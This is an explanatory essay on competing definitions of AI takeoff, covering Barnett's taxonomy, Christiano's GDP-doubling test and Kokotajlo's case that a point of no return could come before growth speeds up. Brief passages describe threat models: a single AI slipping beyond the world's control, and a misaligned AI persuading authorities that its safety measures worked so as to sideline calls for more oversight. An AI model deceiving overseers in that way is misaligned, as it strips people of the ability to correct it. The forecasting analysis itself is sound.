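# Definitions of AI takeoff: Matthew Barnett's taxonomy and Daniel Kokotajlo's case against GDP

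## What does "AI takeoff" mean, and which definitions did Barnett collect?

AI takeoff is the course of events as artificial intelligence goes from modest influence to transformative power. People who study the risks of AI have argued about it since at least 2007, because its pace and shape affect how long governments, companies and researchers would have to react. They mostly describe takeoff as "slow" or "fast", but these terms have caused confusion. Some use "slow takeoff" for a transition that lasts decades, while others have used it for a future in which the world economy doubles every few months.

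Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, repeatedly found that when he asked people what they meant by a slow or fast takeoff, their answers were quite different from what he had assumed. So on 13 February 2020 he posted *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. It lists about a dozen definitions, favoring those that are clearly specified.

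Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability at such work. Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year, the worldwide equivalent of GDP. A timeline is the wait from today until some milestone such as AGI, while a takeoff is what happens around and after that milestone. The two are separate, so someone can expect AGI in forty years and still expect a takeoff that lasts a week.

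Barnett's post lists definitions without organising them into a scheme. Some entries run to several paragraphs, while Ben Goertzel's "semihard" takeoff gets a single sentence. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, identified three ways the definitions vary: whether one AI project far outpaces the rest of the world, how much clock time passes, and what happens to the trend in GDP. Another commenter proposed a different set: the kind of time used, the shape of the curve, whether front runners tend to become unbeatable, and the quantity measured.

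The definitions can also be sorted by what they describe: how far one project pulls ahead, how fast growth gets, how long the transition takes, or how closely progress follows its earlier trend. Neither Barnett nor Shah sorted them this way, and a few definitions fit more than one category.

### How local?

The longest-running dispute on the list is about locality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, described a "foom", or hard takeoff, in which a single AI system quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world can no longer control it. He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements. He later suggested that a foom did not need this mechanism. Barnett notes that one could define a "soft" takeoff as the absence of a hard one. That broad category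 would include both a single project that gains power over fifty years and a thousand projects that transform the world in one year.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the "single system" half of the picture. He expected no AI project, or small group of projects, to outstrip the abilities of everyone else. This is a distributed takeoff, the opposite of a local one. People called his view "slow" because he was arguing against the hard-takeoff camp, but he did not expect anything slow. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage, and human wages rise with computer productivity. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall.

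Barnett reads that paper as an argument that GDP could double within months. The world economy now takes about twenty years to double, so Hanson's takeoff is "slow" only in the sense that no single group gets far ahead of everyone else.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI arrives as a collection of separate systems. Before anyone has one system that can do many different tasks, individual systems can already do each of those tasks better. Drexler also described self-improvement as a continuum, from a system that the whole world works to improve to one that improves itself with almost no outside help. Existing technology already falls somewhere between the two, since engineers use computers to design computers.

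### How fast?

Other definitions are based on economic growth. The most precise is Paul Christiano's GDP-doubling test. Takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Barnett calls the view of people who expect neither "no takeoff". They believe that growth will not accelerate to a very high level, perhaps 30 percent in one year, after AI is developed. In 2020 he named the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff. In support of the position, Barnett points out that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet, which one might naively have expected to be transformative. A person can hold this view and still expect superintelligent computers, but in an economy that keeps growing at 3 percent.

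The slowdown in growth since the 1960s is decent evidence about how computers affect growth, but weaker evidence about AI that can do people's jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two economic modellers of AI, argue that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly raise growth by an order of magnitude, close to Barnett's threshold, mainly because it would let the labour force itself expand rapidly, which personal computers did not do. Economists have since taken up the word "takeoff" in this growth-rate sense. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of explosive growth driven by AI and reports no decisive evidence of takeoff so far.

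### How long?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. He defined takeoff as starting when a machine is roughly at human level and ending at strong superintelligence, meaning intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

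Bostrom had a simple model of what sets the duration, which Katja Grace lays out in a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but after a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it. If the AI's effort is then proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Grace was not convinced by the argument. She doubted that a single project would come to supply most of its own inputs, because the rest of the world supplies so many of them.

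Bostrom's definition has a problem with its end points. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Tobias Baumann argues that there may never be a time when "human-level" is a sensible description of AI. Machines are already superhuman at chess and poor at other things. When an AI system first matches people at every intellectual task, it will have just overcome its worst weakness and will have surpassed people at most tasks long before. On this view, human-level AI marks the end of the transition, whereas Bostrom puts it at the start.

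Baumann's replacement is the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. Takeoff lasts as long as it takes that share to go from, say, 10 percent to 90 percent. He also measures that time in three ways. Physical time is what a clock shows. Economic time counts doublings of the economy. At present the economy doubles about every twenty years, so a fourfold expansion counts as forty years of economic time however quickly it happens. Political time similarly measures changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values. Baumann thought a takeoff could well be quick in physical time but much slower in economic or political time.

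His measure, AI's share of the economy, also has a problem, which a commenter on Barnett's post pointed out. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, the companies selling it may earn very little even while AI does much of the world's work. Revenue figures would then understate AI's contribution, perhaps badly.

More recently, Ajeya Cotra called "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery terms on the blog Planned Obsolescence and proposed measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI had automated all their intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, these fields would make centuries of progress in months or less. Even the slow view leads to an unrecognisable world within years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

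### How continuous?

Barnett's own contribution to the list is continuous takeoff, which he had defined as a scenario in which the development of powerful AI roughly follows the path people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. He built the definition by inverting a measure that Katja Grace uses at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

Grace measures a discontinuity in years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* does this by extending the past trend of some metric of progress and counting how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance delivered at once. If a metric has been rising by 50 points a year and one advance puts it 250 points above the trend, that is a five-year discontinuity. Machine chess had one of about this size in 2007. Grace excludes first appearances, because going from no scooters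 of a certain brand to one is infinitely many years of progress but uninteresting. She also acknowledges that choosing how to extend the trend takes judgment.

When AI Impacts began looking, jumps equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress seemed rare. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a later, larger search of 37 technological trends, which found ten events that each contributed more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Because the project went looking for jumps, that ratio is probably a poor guide to how often an ordinary technology jumps.

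Barnett records two objections to "continuous". One is that a mathematically continuous curve can still be very steep, so some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental". Barnett had largely granted this the year before, and it affects only the label, not the definition. His *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of GANs, a type of image-generating network, whose progress was continuous but very quick. They produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, though no paper improved greatly on the one before it.

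The other, stronger objection is that Barnett's definition doesn't specify how long a past trend to extend. Hanson reads economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, and technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800. A forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the industrial revolution. Whether the industrial revolution counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on whether one extends the trend of the previous century or of the previous ten thousand years.

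A later essay, *continuous takeoff is a bad name*, also objects to the label, because whether progress is continuous doesn't determine how predictable it is. An S-shaped curve is continuous but hard to extrapolate from its early part, while the next step of a regular staircase is easy to predict even though the staircase is discontinuous. The essay suggests the terms "historical" and "ahistorical" progress instead, which are closer to what Barnett's definition describes.

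The list also includes two related minor entries. Accelerating change, which people associate with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is similar to continuous takeoff but narrower, because it requires capabilities to follow smooth exponential curves. The "event horizon" is nearly the opposite, a point after which present models of future progress fail.

### One history under five definitions

An invented history shows how far the verdicts can come apart. AGI arrives at the start of 2031, and strong superintelligence in Bostrom's sense at the start of 2035. Capabilities keep to the trend of the 2020s throughout, and no single advance is worth more than two years of earlier progress. A dozen companies in several countries stay within a few months of one another. World output had been growing by 3 percent a year, and then this happens:

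| Year | Growth in world output | Output at year's end (start of 2031 = 100) | AI's share of output at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 4% | 104 | 5% |
| 2032 | 6% | 110 | 10% |
| 2033 | 12% | 123 | 20% |
| 2034 | 30% | 161 | 40% |
| 2035 | 110% | 337 | 72% |
| 2036 | 150% | 843 | 90% |

This is a soft takeoff by Yudkowsky's definition, because no single system gets far ahead of the others. It is continuous by Barnett's definition, which many people would describe as "slow". Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, so this one, at four years, is moderate.

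The takeoff is fast by Christiano's GDP-doubling test because output more than doubles in 2035 alone, after rising only 61 percent over the previous four years.

Baumann's measure can be calculated in calendar time or economic time. AI's share rises from 10 percent at the end of 2032 to 90 percent at the end of 2036, which is four calendar years. Output grows 7.6-fold in that period, or about 2.9 doublings. At twenty years per doubling, that is 59 years of economic time.

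The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern that makes the same events both "continuous" and "fast" is quite natural. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely raises the total. In the table, AI's own output at least doubles every year from 2032 onwards, yet the world economy grows by just 12 percent in 2033. The total grows very fast only once AI makes up a large part of it, and by then AI is close to transformative.

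### The trouble with "slow"

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon complains that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth". He had long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. He suspects the usage spread because Christiano, who popularised it, happened to expect both smoother progress and a longer wait.

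A smooth takeoff need not take longer to reach powerful AI than a sharp one, and Raemon weakly expects it to get there sooner. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so the gains start to compound early, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon worries most that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time. He would prefer that everyone say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

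Part of this dispute arises because "fast" has two ordinary meanings. Raemon uses it to mean how soon takeoff arrives. A reader who later reviewed the post took it to mean the slope of the curve, which makes a sharp takeoff faster even if it comes later. The word "smooth" leaves some ambiguity too. A commenter on Raemon's post imagines that superintelligence takes 10^34 computing operations and the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33, about a third as many. Developers get from one to the other in a year by adding hardware, without a sudden leap, so the takeoff is both smooth and short, though it may still be decades away.

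Another commenter thought any pair of opposites carried too little information, since some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and others if it lasts more than six months. Thomas Larsen took a similar view in 2026 in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*. He would drop "fast" and "slow" takeoff and have people say how far apart they expect particular milestones to be, such as the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy. Someone replying to him agreed that the names are bad but wanted to keep the spectrum from smooth to sharp, arguing that people in AI safety have disagreed about it for about ten years and that a list of dates would hide the reasons why.

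## How does Christiano's GDP-doubling test work, and what does it show so far?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed his test in a February 2018 essay arguing that takeoff would probably be slow. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in one year, to double over eight years before it first doubled in two, and so on.

To double in n years, output must grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. This means growth of 100 percent a year for a one-year doubling, about 19 percent for a four-year doubling and about 9 percent for an eight-year doubling. At 3 percent, roughly the present rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at around six times the present rate.

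The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explains in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), his critique of the test. Without that condition, nearly every takeoff would count as slow. Suppose output doubles during 2035, after growing a little in each of the three years before. Output then more than doubles between the start of 2032 and the end of 2035, so a four-year interval ending slightly before the end of 2035 already contains a doubling.

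The test compares the dates of two doublings, so it gives no clear result in a third outcome, where the economy never doubles within one year. Growth might stay near 3 percent, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", or it might speed up only to four-year doublings. Christiano also allowed for a single dominant power that halts growth before even the four-year doubling. Human extinction would not necessarily prevent a result, at least as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* interprets the test, because the output of an economy run by AIs would still count.

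### Why Christiano measured output

Christiano thought the fast and slow takeoff camps mostly disagreed about what happens before anyone builds AGI. He expected weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world by then. On the fast view, weaker systems are much less useful, so AGI arrives in a world that looks much like 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage. A slow takeoff in his sense therefore means that AI has more impact, and sooner relative to AGI. He expected AI to push economic growth to perhaps 50 percent a year some years before growth reached 100 percent.

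Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. Developers would therefore build the worse version first, and it would change the economy. He thought history strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The best counterargument Christiano knew of was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. If the AI that comes just before AGI resembles a chimpanzee, it will not be very useful, and takeoff will probably be fast. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers will be trying to make every AI system useful. That is a good reason to expect developers to work on usefulness at each stage, but they might still succeed only near the end.

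### A model with two kinds of output

In the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano reduced the dispute to a simple model. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output grows by 3 percent a year, and AI output multiplies by g each year.

Take the moment when the first one-year doubling begins, and call human output at that moment 1 and AI output a. Total output is 1 + a, and a year later it is 1.03 + ga. For the total to double, 1.03 + ga must equal 2(1 + a), which gives

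a = 0.97 / (g − 2)

It is then easy to go back four years and see how much output has grown.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output relative to human output when the doubling year begins | Rise in world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2-fold | slow |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7-fold | fast |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3-fold | fast |

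The boundary is where AI output multiplies by about 3.2 each year. With slower growth, AI has to become a large part of the economy before it can double the total in a year, and that takes long enough for a four-year doubling to happen first. With faster growth, a fairly small AI sector can double the total by itself. If AI output grows no faster than doubling each year, the one-year doubling never happens, because the human part of the economy keeps total growth below 100 percent.

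Even in the slow cases, GDP growth looks ordinary for years. If AI output starts at 0.1 percent of human output in the tripling case, world growth is 3.2 percent in the first year, then 3.6, 4.7, 7.8, 16, 37 and 78 percent. Someone watching GDP would see little sign of takeoff until about the fourth year.

Christiano did not think that people and AI would be perfect substitutes. He expected some complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. AI then raises total output while it is still a small part of the economy, and more of the growth comes before the one-year doubling. Economists often model this by adding an extra term, for example:

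output = human + AI + 2√(human × AI)

With this formula and AI multiplying by 4 each year, world output rises 2.9-fold in the four years before the doubling year, instead of 1.7-fold. The same AI progress now counts as slow takeoff, and the boundary between slow and fast moves from AI multiplying by about 3.2 each year to about 6.6. The size of the extra term is an assumption, but the example shows how much the test's result depends on complementarity.

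Christiano saw perhaps a 30 percent chance that "horizon length", the length of the tasks that AI can carry through, would create enough complementarity by itself to make takeoff clearly slow. A commenter disagreed, believing that complementarity is low enough to ignore. The commenter called this a crux and would also expect a slow takeoff if complementarity were higher.

Several other things would slow growth. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as labour, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the results. Investment in AI has been growing very quickly, but spending becomes harder to scale up once companies spend hundreds of billions.

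However, AI systems may go into AI research far more readily than people do. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched billions. Christiano concluded that some reasonable ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much one values AI research compared with other mental work.

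### Has the economy ever done this before?

Christiano chose the four-to-one ratio so that only an acceleration sharper than any earlier one would count as a fast takeoff.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), whose corresponding author is Kokotajlo, tests whether Christiano succeeded. It uses Wikipedia's historical estimates of gross world product, most of which come from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculates how long output had taken to double, then looks for an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long and finished before the later one began.

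It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The second exception roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution is not an exception, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff.

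There was also a near miss, when output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. It does not technically count, because an earlier 1,200-year interval, ending in AD 1200, did contain a doubling. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

The evidence for the exceptions is weak. Economists estimate output in 10,000 BC largely from population, assuming that output per person hardly changed. For the earlier exception, AI Impacts had to extend a sparse record backwards. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, so the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at that rate. AI Impacts' page also has a note from May 2020 that its spreadsheet is "temporarily wrong".

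When someone pointed the study out to him, Christiano accepted that his claim about precedents was wrong. He remained somewhat sceptical of the numbers and expected later revisions to make the early accelerations look gentler. A fast takeoff would still be the first in about 5,000 years.

### What odds do people give?

When he proposed the test, Christiano gave a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff. He later raised this to 40–50 percent, but put almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary. He gave less than a 10 percent chance of a sudden jump from a fairly normal world to superintelligence.

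Kokotajlo had put the probability of a fast takeoff at 70 percent using his own intuitive sense of "fast." Using Christiano's test, he put it at about 85 percent, though his expectations about what would happen had not changed.

His reasons for the higher number came from Rob Bensinger, who had set out what he took to be Yudkowsky's view. On that view, a slow takeoff requires many things to go a particular way. Someone has to develop AI that can double the economy in four years without leading to superintelligence in that time. Companies then have to use it across many industries, and regulators have to let them. If superintelligence arrives before the four years are up, the slow takeoff doesn't happen. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was roughly his view.

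A slow takeoff may be more likely than the long list of conditions makes it seem, because several of them tend to be met together. AI capable of doubling the economy would give companies an enormous incentive to use it and governments a strong reason to allow it. Timing is a more serious problem, because it gets worse the sooner one expects superintelligence.

### Revenue as an earlier signal

Since GDP barely changes until late in a takeoff, Christiano suggested in 2023 using an earlier signal, the revenue of large, general AI systems. On the slow view, this revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, it should be lower, but it is unclear by how much. Christiano spread the fast view's prediction evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million, which a few people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, so each of the six factors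 of ten in that range gets a sixth of the probability.

He guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. By then it would have passed through two of the six factors of ten, so a third of the fast view's probability would be gone. On the slow view, revenue would get at least that far, so the evidence would favour the slow view by 1 to 2/3, or 1.5 to 1. At $100 billion, only a third of the fast view's probability would be left, and the evidence would favour the slow view by 3 to 1. Someone who had started with even odds would then give the slow view a probability of 75 percent.

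In this scheme, no revenue figure below $10 trillion can favour the fast view, because explosive growth has to begin first. Christiano accepted this. If one person thinks the world will end at midnight and another thinks it could end at any moment before then, the second view becomes less likely with every hour that passes uneventfully.

A researcher who expected a fast takeoff objected that the view makes no such prediction. He thought current language models were not early versions of AGI, so their revenue had nothing to do with takeoff. In his view, ordinary AI might become as important as the internet and then level off, with AGI arriving separately. He argued that everyone had long known there was at least $1 billion of work for such systems, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year.

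Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must at least think that AI will not transform the economy before AGI, because otherwise AGI would no longer be the event that matters. He added that if they expect revenue to level off, they should say where, and why $1 trillion would be possible but $10 trillion would not.

The objection does undermine the 3-to-1 figure, which depends entirely on the even spread. Someone who always expected ordinary AI to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion has no reason to change their mind at $100 billion. But the revenue since 2023 is evidence against the view that AI would earn little before AGI.

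### Both measures in late 2026

World output shows no sign of takeoff. The International Monetary Fund expects growth to fall from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026, then rise to 3.4 percent in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). AI affects growth mainly through investment. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the AI boom is offsetting the damage from high oil and gas prices.

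OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue is well past the $100 billion mark, which it reached by July according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Anthropic's revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. These figures are run rates, which extrapolate a short period's revenue to a full year, and OpenAI does not disclose how it calculates its own.

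The two add up to about $131 billion, which by Christiano's formula favours the slow view by about 3.2 to 1. A broader count would favour it more. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that companies need $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in extra AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending, about five to six times the most generous estimate of what they earn from AI now. That implies current revenue of around half a trillion dollars, and odds of between 4 and 5 to 1 in favour of the slow view. But broad counts can include the same money twice, once when a customer pays an AI company and again when that company pays for its computers.

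Even so, $131 billion is only about a tenth of 1 percent of world output. In the tripling example, AI at that size lifts world growth from 3.0 to 3.2 percent. The IMF estimates that closing the Strait of Hormuz reduced growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, so an oil shock can easily hide an effect as small as AI's. One would expect growth of 3.1 percent at this stage of either a slow or a fast takeoff.

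The growth rate of AI revenue suggests the opposite of what its level suggests. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times its revenue a year earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Their combined revenue grew between five- and sixfold.

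If all AI output kept growing at that pace, takeoff would be fast in the simple model and slow in the version with complementarity. It probably won't keep that pace for long, because OpenAI's run rate has already stopped rising. Two companies' sales are also a rough guide to AI output. The boom counts against the fast view on Christiano's revenue measure, but if it continued, it would make a fast takeoff by his GDP test more likely.

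A simpler argument from 2025 also leads to the conclusion that takeoff is fast. Christiano had said that very powerful AI would emerge in a world where AI had already changed a great deal. But world output had not doubled in four years, or visibly responded to AI at all. So anyone who thought that takeoff had already begun, or that superintelligence was only a few years away, was describing a jump from an economy that AI had barely changed, which Christiano would call fast. Another participant in the discussion thought that takeoff had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, with AI better than most people at some tasks and already speeding up programming and mathematics. That may well be true, but Christiano's claim was about AI's effect on society as a whole.

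The argument holds only if the one-year doubling comes soon. Suppose it begins at the start of 2031. For takeoff to be slow, a four-year doubling would have to finish by the end of 2030. If the IMF's forecast for 2027 is right, that would require growth of about 25 percent a year from 2028 to 2030. If the one-year doubling begins in 2040 instead, there is plenty of time for a four-year doubling first, and 3 percent growth in 2026 is almost no evidence about which kind of takeoff it will be.

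## Why does Kokotajlo reject GDP as the measure?

Christiano's test measures how quickly AI changes the economy. Kokotajlo thinks people who worry about AI risk should instead watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that this could easily happen while world output is still growing at its usual rate.

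The point of no return may come well before an AI takes control of anything. It could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, the day that system finishes training, or years earlier if weaker AI has already sent things badly off course. Kokotajlo doubts it will be a single day and expects people to lose influence over the future gradually, over a longer period.

Kokotajlo was partly answering arguments he kept hearing. Some people told him that transformative AI had to be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth. Others said that anyone who saw a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 should see almost the same chance of 8 percent growth by 2025. Both arguments fail if AI's effect on growth comes late.

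### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo first asks what could make the world economy grow noticeably faster, by which he means 9 percent a year or more. He thinks it very unlikely that fusion power, space mining or 3D printing will do it within twenty years, which leaves AI. He concludes that growth will speed up some time after AI becomes capable of causing it to, once companies have put that AI to use.

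A point of no return would also be an effect of AI, but it may require different capabilities and come after a different delay. The gap between the two events is:

gap = (arrival of dangerous AI + its delay) − (arrival of growth-boosting AI + its delay)

Suppose growth-boosting AI arrives in 2029 and takes five years to spread, while dangerous AI arrives in 2031 and takes one year to cause a point of no return. The point of no return then comes in 2032, two years before growth speeds up, even though the growth-boosting AI arrived first. If the delays are swapped, growth speeds up in 2030 and the point of no return comes in 2036.

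The two events coincide only if the capabilities and the delays both match, or if the differences cancel out. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects that. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first, but accepts that it could coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

GDP is an unreliable warning as long as we don't know whether AI will transform the economy before the point of no return. To show that the point of no return will *probably* come first, Kokotajlo needs reasons to think that dangerous AI will arrive earlier or act faster than AI that transforms the economy.

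### How growth could come second

His first reason is that new AI capabilities tend to be very expensive at first. To automate most jobs, AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them, but a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for one very capable adviser. The same money would pay about 6,000 people $60,000 a year each.

Deploying AI widely enough to transform the economy also takes time, because companies have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms. A political or military takeover can be quicker. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, though Kokotajlo admits that many wars last longer. An AI with bad goals might not even have to take over. If it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked, it could neutralise the people calling for more of them, and delay would then favour it. People using weaker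 AI to win the same argument could have a similar effect.

Progress in AI research might make the delay worse. If each generation of AI helps build the next, several better generations could arrive while companies are still installing the first. One of those might be dangerous before the first has had much effect on GDP.

In other scenarios, rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves, as in a cold war, so the economic benefits never reach the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer deal with the risks. Finally, causing a catastrophe might be easier than raising growth. Kokotajlo points out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could make the world economy grow much faster.

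Kokotajlo argues that several such routes make it more likely that at least one leads to a point of no return before growth speeds up. This is true, but how much more likely depends on how independent the routes are. Five independent routes with a 15 percent chance each give a 56 percent chance that at least one happens. If all five depend on the same thing, such as slow deployment, the chance could be as low as 15 percent.

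Kokotajlo later asked Christiano how likely he found these scenarios. Christiano gave figures that he called unreliable and made up on the spot:

| Scenario | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff by the GDP-doubling test | 25% |
| AI lets a small group take over the world before it speeds up growth | 10% |
| Many actors can make weapons of mass destruction before growth speeds up | 5% |
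| Leading projects withhold AI from the economy but stay ahead | 5% |

These add up to at most 45 percent, and Christiano did not think the point of no return would necessarily come first in most of the scenarios. He saw about a 50 percent chance that AI persuasion would make influential people's beliefs worse on balance at some point before growth sped up. He gave lower odds to larger or longer-lasting harm.

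He doubted that the leader would withhold its AI, because another country could deploy its own AI widely and outgrow the leader, unless the leader was very far ahead. Someone replied that the lead need not be enormous. If selling a technology shows rivals how it works, a project may do better to keep it secret. Extra revenue also helps a rival less if money can't buy more chips or researchers.

Christiano's more basic objection was that the "point of no return" is ambiguous, because it depends on what people could have done differently. If people only do what they were going to do anyway, the outcome may have been inevitable since before AI existed. With unprecedented political will, they could change course very late, and Christiano expected economic growth to exceed 100 percent a year before that chance was gone. He knew of no reasonable definition under which the point of no return was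 very likely to come before a significant acceleration in growth.

Kokotajlo's concept of a point of no return has a weakness, because two people can agree about every event and still date that point decades apart. This doesn't make GDP a better warning, but until someone specifies which actions still count as possible, it is hard to assess his claim that the point of no return will probably come before GDP growth accelerates.

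### Do the dangerous and useful skills arrive together?

Kokotajlo also sketches an argument that GDP is a poor guide whether or not the strategically important AI skills arrive together. If they arrive together, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and growth speeds up only after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the skills that transform the economy may come before or after the dangerous ones.

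The first half needs an extra assumption, because skills can arrive together but gradually. Kokotajlo describes a stage at which AI can do everything, but badly and expensively. He is right if that stage lasts a few weeks, but if it lasts five years, companies will find uses for mediocre AI, and growth and danger will rise together, which would make GDP a fairly good guide. Christiano expects something close to the longer case.

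The second half is stronger, but it supports only the claim that GDP is noisy. Skills that arrive separately could still be closely correlated, since better reasoning and cheaper computing help with both business and politics. To get from "before or after" to "probably before", Kokotajlo has to rely on the arguments about cost and delay.

### Was the world's future settled by 1700?

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Nobody in the year 1000 could have known which culture would dominate the world, but by then it was fairly clear, and people elsewhere could do little about it. Yet world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. The industrial revolution didn't begin until around 1760, and growth didn't really take off until about 1850.

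Christiano compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. On Kokotajlo's reading of history, that comparison implies the decisive events could be over before growth visibly speeds up.

Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. He used population as a rough guide to output and calculated these yearly growth rates:

| Period | Britain | Spain | World |
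|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14 percent a year was very fast by earlier standards. If output had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have risen about 4,000-fold. Standard estimates put the actual increase closer to 50-fold, though Christiano called them "kind of made-up".

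Kokotajlo replied with figures showing that growth in world output reached 0.4 percent a year in the half-century before 1700. He said an observer could first have suspected a new era of growth around then, when the point of no return had already passed. Christiano offered a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and people realise only at the end of the second doubling that the economy has changed. He said that would not surprise him, and that if it was what Kokotajlo had in mind, they might not disagree about much.

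Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had believed for scenarios with a larger gap between growth and the point of no return, but he still thought those scenarios were plausible. He also agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first.

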